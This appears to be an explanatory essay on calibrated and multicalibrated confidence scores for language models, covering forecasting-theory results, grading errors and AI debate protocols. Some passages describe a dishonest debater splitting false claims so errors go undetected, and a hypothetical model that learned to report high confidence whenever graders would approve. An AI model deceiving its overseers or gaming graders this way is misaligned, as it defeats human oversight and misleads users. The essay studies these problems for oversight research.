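When a good doctor says "I'm 90% sure", a patient usually assumes that the doctor knows the subject, is talking about this particular case, is trying to get the answer right and is saying what they think. A multicalibrated score of 0.90 does not by itself guarantee any of these things.

### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. In this example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), both forecasters are calibrated, but only the first can tell which days will be rainy. Similarly, a language model that gave every answer a confidence score equal to its average accuracy would pass an overall calibration test.

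A forecaster can match the average without knowing it in advance. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a rule that forecasts a 0% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.001 of the fraction of days with rain. Yet if it rains every other day, starting with the first, every forecast is wrong.

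Matching the average is weaker than calibration, which this rule fails badly, since a dry day follows every forecast of 100%. But Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also achieve calibration, whatever the weather does. Their later survey gives a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather:

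1. Fix the number of days and let the forecaster use only multiples of 10%. The forecaster's loss is the calibration error at the end.
2. Suppose the opponent has to announce a plan first, by giving the probability of every possible sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it. Rounding changes it by at most 5 points, so over a long sequence the calibration error is small.
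3. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, going first costs a player nothing if that player can randomise.
4. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that does equally well on average without hearing the plan.

The forecaster needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model's fixed confidence score can't adjust to outcomes this way, but something similar can happen when a developer fits a correction to the score. The correction may reflect only how often the model is right in each group.

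### More rules and harder tests

Checking more groups makes a forecaster's ignorance easier to detect. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of weather that repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% matches the frequency of rain on both odd and even days. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, so checking the forecast on just those days reveals the error.

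However, an ignorant forecaster can satisfy many such rules at once. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any list of rules, even an infinite one, some forecasting scheme is calibrated on every subsequence the rules pick out, whatever the outcomes. The list could include every rule a computer program can carry out, although Lehrer notes in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that no program could then carry out the forecasting scheme. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, with no date by which the forecasts must be calibrated.

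Sandroni showed separately that the problem extends beyond calibration. If a test reaches a verdict in finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same high probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests the examiner might use and how likely each one is, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of this kind.

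These proofs put no limit on the forecaster's computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) found quick tests that a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities could pass only by solving very hard problems. In one test, the sequence of outcomes may spell out a large number in binary, followed by its prime factors. The test fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave them a probability below, for example, 5%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time.

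An ignorant forecaster could be tested on any number, so to fool the test it must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 5%. Anyone could then draw factors at random from its forecasts and check them by multiplication, and about 60 draws would find the right ones with 95% probability. A forecaster that fooled the test could therefore be used to factor large numbers, and much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that nobody can do this efficiently.

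Fortnow and Vohra's result shows only that stricter tests exist. It does not make calibration tests harder to pass. Their factoring test uses the probability assigned to a whole sequence, whereas a forecaster working online can pass a test of calibration within a short list of groups with modest computation.

A better defence of multicalibration is that a forecaster's ignorance matters less as the class of tested groups gets richer. Suppose it almost always rains after two dry days in a row. If the class includes the days that follow two dry days, a forecaster must give rain a probability near 100% on those days to pass. Those forecasts will be right even if the forecaster has no theory of the weather. The same holds for a model's confidence score on chemistry questions if chemistry is in the class. Outside the class, the score may be no better than a base rate.

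### Requiring accuracy as well

A standard can also require accuracy directly. Foster and Hart argue that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. In their example, where it rains every other day, the expert's Brier score is 0 and the other forecaster's is 0.25.

Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. The simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original squared calibration error, even if an adversary picks both the weather and the original forecasts. They call this calibeating.

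Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual squared measure is also calibrated by every proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. The choice of rule still matters when comparing forecasters' accuracy, because the one with the better Brier score can be worse by another proper rule, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

For example, suppose half of a model's claims are correct, and two calibrated scores are available:

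| Score | Values | Brier score | Hours saved per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 for half of the claims, 0.15 for the other half | 0.128 | 0 |
| B | 1 for a fifth of the claims, 0.375 for the rest | 0.188 | 0.2 |

The last column is for the engineer from the earlier example, who saves an hour by using a correct answer without checking it and relies only on scores above 0.9. Score A has the better Brier score but never exceeds 0.9, so the engineer would prefer score B. A standard that requires accuracy therefore has to specify which decisions the scores will inform.

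An audit also needs something to compare the model with. Foster and Vohra's survey notes that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone, because nobody knows how low a score the true probabilities would get. An auditor could require a model to beat a constant forecast of its own base rate by some margin, or to do well in a comparison with a rival. The survey describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given the other's forecasts. An ignorant forecaster can't pass it. For language models, this would mean using a second model's scores to define groups. The rival has to know something, however, because Olszewski and Sandroni found that forecasters can all pass a comparative test if none of them knows the truth.

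### The probability of a single claim

Suppose a patient asks a model whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the model outputs "yes" with a score of 0.95. Like the claim about Springfield, the claim that the drugs are safe together is already either true or false, so the 0.95 describes a collection of claims that includes it.

Perdomo and Recht similarly view probabilities in forecasting in general as a form of bookkeeping about past outcomes, which need not be random. Applying the same numbers to the next case requires assuming that the future will resemble the past, and no theorem about past forecasts can prove that assumption.

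It would be better to know the true probability for each claim, but no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Imagine a method that promises an interval containing a claim's true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the claims are like. It learns from 10,000 labelled claims, all different, and then has to give an interval for a new one. Compare two possible situations:

- Every claim has a 70% chance of being correct, so every interval should contain 0.70.
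- Every claim is already settled, and a random 70% of them are correct. The interval should contain 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one.

The labels look the same in both situations, so the method can't distinguish them. In the second, it can't separate correct claims from incorrect ones either. To be right 90% of the time there, its interval has to run from 0 to 1, which makes it useless, in at least two thirds of cases. More labels don't help as long as every new claim is unlike the old ones. Detommaso and colleagues cite 2014 work by Lei and Wasserman for the general form of this limit.

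Multicalibration avoids this limit by covering only averages over groups that are large enough to contain many labelled claims.

A surgeon who quotes a 5% risk of complications is describing earlier patients, and a language model's confidence score has the same limitation. A score of 0.95 is the best number available to someone who knows only the score and the claim's groups. A patient with kidney disease knows more than that, and if no group covers kidney disease, the score may be badly wrong for them. Even when it is right, 50 of every 1,000 patients with that score will get a wrong answer, and the score doesn't identify which ones. A hospital that handles all 1,000 cases can plan for 50 mistakes, but a patient who asks once can't spread the risk this way.

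### When graders share the model's mistakes

Multicalibration compares scores with labels, and labels can be wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 health questions, and 200 of them touch on a popular misconception that the graders believe too:

| Questions | Number | Marked correct | Actually correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 720 | 720 | 0.90 |
| About the misconception | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.90 |
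| All | 1,000 | 900 | 740 | 0.90 |

According to the labels, the score is perfectly calibrated, both overall and in each group. In fact, it is 16 points too high overall and 80 points too high for questions about the misconception. Adding that group to the class doesn't help, because the graders make the same mistake there. More labels from the same graders don't help either, because they would only make the score predict the graders' approval more precisely.

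Grading errors are much easier to correct for when they follow a known pattern. If graders mislabel 10% of claims at random, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Anyone who knows the error rate can calculate the true accuracy from the measured one.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) extends this idea to several kinds of incomplete label. In one, the auditor has some claims known to be correct and many with no label. To measure a group's error at one score, the auditor needs the sum of the scores, which requires no labels, and the number of correct claims. The auditor can work out that number from the overall accuracy and the share of known correct claims that fall in the group.

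For example, suppose chemistry answers with a score of 0.80 make up 20% of all claims and 20% of the claims known to be correct. If the overall accuracy is 70%, correct answers in this group make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of all claims. The group's accuracy is therefore 14/20 = 70%, and the score is 10 points too high. But an auditor who believed the overall accuracy was 80% would get 16/20 = 80% and find no error. The result also depends on the known correct claims being a random sample of all correct claims, not just the easiest to verify.

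The method can work even without labelled claims if the auditor has two sets of claims whose overall accuracies are known and different. Suppose that chemistry answers with a score of 0.80 make up 24% of a set with 80% accuracy and 16% of a set with 40% accuracy. Suppose also that correct claims have the same mix of topics and scores in both sets, and that incorrect claims do too. Solving two equations, one for each set, then gives the share of these chemistry answers among correct claims (28%) and among incorrect ones (8%). Their accuracy in the first set is therefore 0.8 × 0.28/0.24, or about 93%.

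Futami and Ishida tested their estimates on four tabular datasets with six kinds of predictor. In two settings, the estimates mostly agreed with those from clean labels. They were less reliable in a third, where each correct example came with a probability estimated by another model. Corrections fitted to incomplete labels also improved calibration on photographs and online comments. The experiments didn't include answers from language models. Futami and Ishida also say that needing reliable overall proportions is a main limitation.

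None of this solves the problem of the shared misconception. Correcting for it would require knowing how often graders approve false claims about that subject, which only someone who knows the truth could determine. At best, a standard can require better grading for a sample of claims, for example by specialists or laboratory tests, but that works only for claims that someone can check.

### Claims that nobody can check directly

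AI debate is a proposal for judging answers that are too complex for people to check. Two models argue about an answer, breaking it into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. Earlier versions had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest model splits a false claim so that neither model can find the error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A model claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one of these subclaims must be false. But finding which one would require factoring the number.

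Their solution gives the second model a different job. It no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is:

1. The first model, the prover, answers a question, and the second, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims.
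4. The prover earns points if these imply a different probability for the original claim, in the direction it named, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. At the last level, they compare the estimator's probability with a human judgement instead.

Suppose exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor, and neither the estimator nor the prover can compute which one. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance. The true answer is already settled as "no" for nine ranges and "yes" for one, so none of these probabilities matches the truth. They still have a clear use here, because the prover can't gain on average by challenging them. If it challenges 10% as too high for some range, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages out to zero.

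Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator, somewhat larger than the prover, whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. The proof uses a version of outcome indistinguishability for several answers at once, adapted from Dwork and colleagues. This connects the paper to multicalibration, but it doesn't show that a trained estimator would be multicalibrated for any list of subjects.

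The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it can't be run, because every step needs the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training produces one. The bound on the estimator's size also grows by a factor of eight or more with each extra subclaim per step, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

The argument also has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims only slightly affect the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a few flawed ones don't matter, but if 50 of 99 do, a single flawed study reverses the majority. A long mathematical proof can be unstable in the same way. Honest provers can lose with unstable arguments, though dishonest ones still can't win with them on average. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

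*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that doesn't use probabilities. The second model either objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to examine. If the prover's claim that two thirds of the studies support the drug is false, at least a quarter of the studies counted as supporting it must be misdescribed, so picking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of hitting a false subclaim. Over three levels of such arguments, the chance of reaching an error is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred repetitions will almost certainly expose it. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. For stable arguments, judging claims that people can't check may therefore not require calibrated probabilities.

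Both protocols still rely on human judgement at the last level. If the human judges share a misconception with the models, the debate can reach the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the remaining problems.

### Whose confidence the score reports

A corrected score may be poor evidence of what the model represents as likely. A forecaster who says 25% before every rainy day and 75% before every dry day gets a Brier score of 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days it was given turns 25% into 100% and 75% into 0%, and the new forecasts are perfect. In the same way, a model could consistently state the opposite of what it represents internally and still get an excellent corrected score. Its stated confidence only has to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the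 correction uses the labelled data to determine what each number means.

For many users, it doesn't matter whether a calibrated score comes from the model itself or from a later correction, because the case for acting on it is the same. Someone whose kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high can subtract 50 and still measure ingredients accurately. A correction is also easier to check than a model's honesty, because checking it takes only labelled claims.

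The case for honesty is strongest on questions nobody can check. Suppose two models both say "90% sure" on questions that people can check, and both are right 70% of the time. A correction lowers both models' confidence to 70%. One model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, while the other has learned in training to say 90% whenever graders are likely to approve. On questions nobody can check, the first model may still be right 70% of the time and the second only 30%. The correction gives both models 70% confidence there too, and no test on the checkable questions could tell them apart.

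If the second model reported what it internally represents as likely, users would have some information about those questions that didn't come from graders. Honesty alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can sincerely report a high probability for something false. But for unlabelled questions, an honest report might be the only evidence users have about a model's uncertainty.

A calibration test compares only scores and labels, so it can't establish honesty, which would take evidence from inside the model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments come close to providing that evidence. A small network that read the models' hidden states found errors that the scores didn't reflect, which suggests that the models contained information that never reached the scores. However, the network was trained on correctness labels, so the result doesn't show that a model represented an answer as doubtful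 and reported something else.

Damani and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence, so the number at least comes from the model itself. But the training reward also depends on labels. A model could get a high reward by learning to predict the graders' labels, and its stated confidence on unlabeled questions would still be untested.
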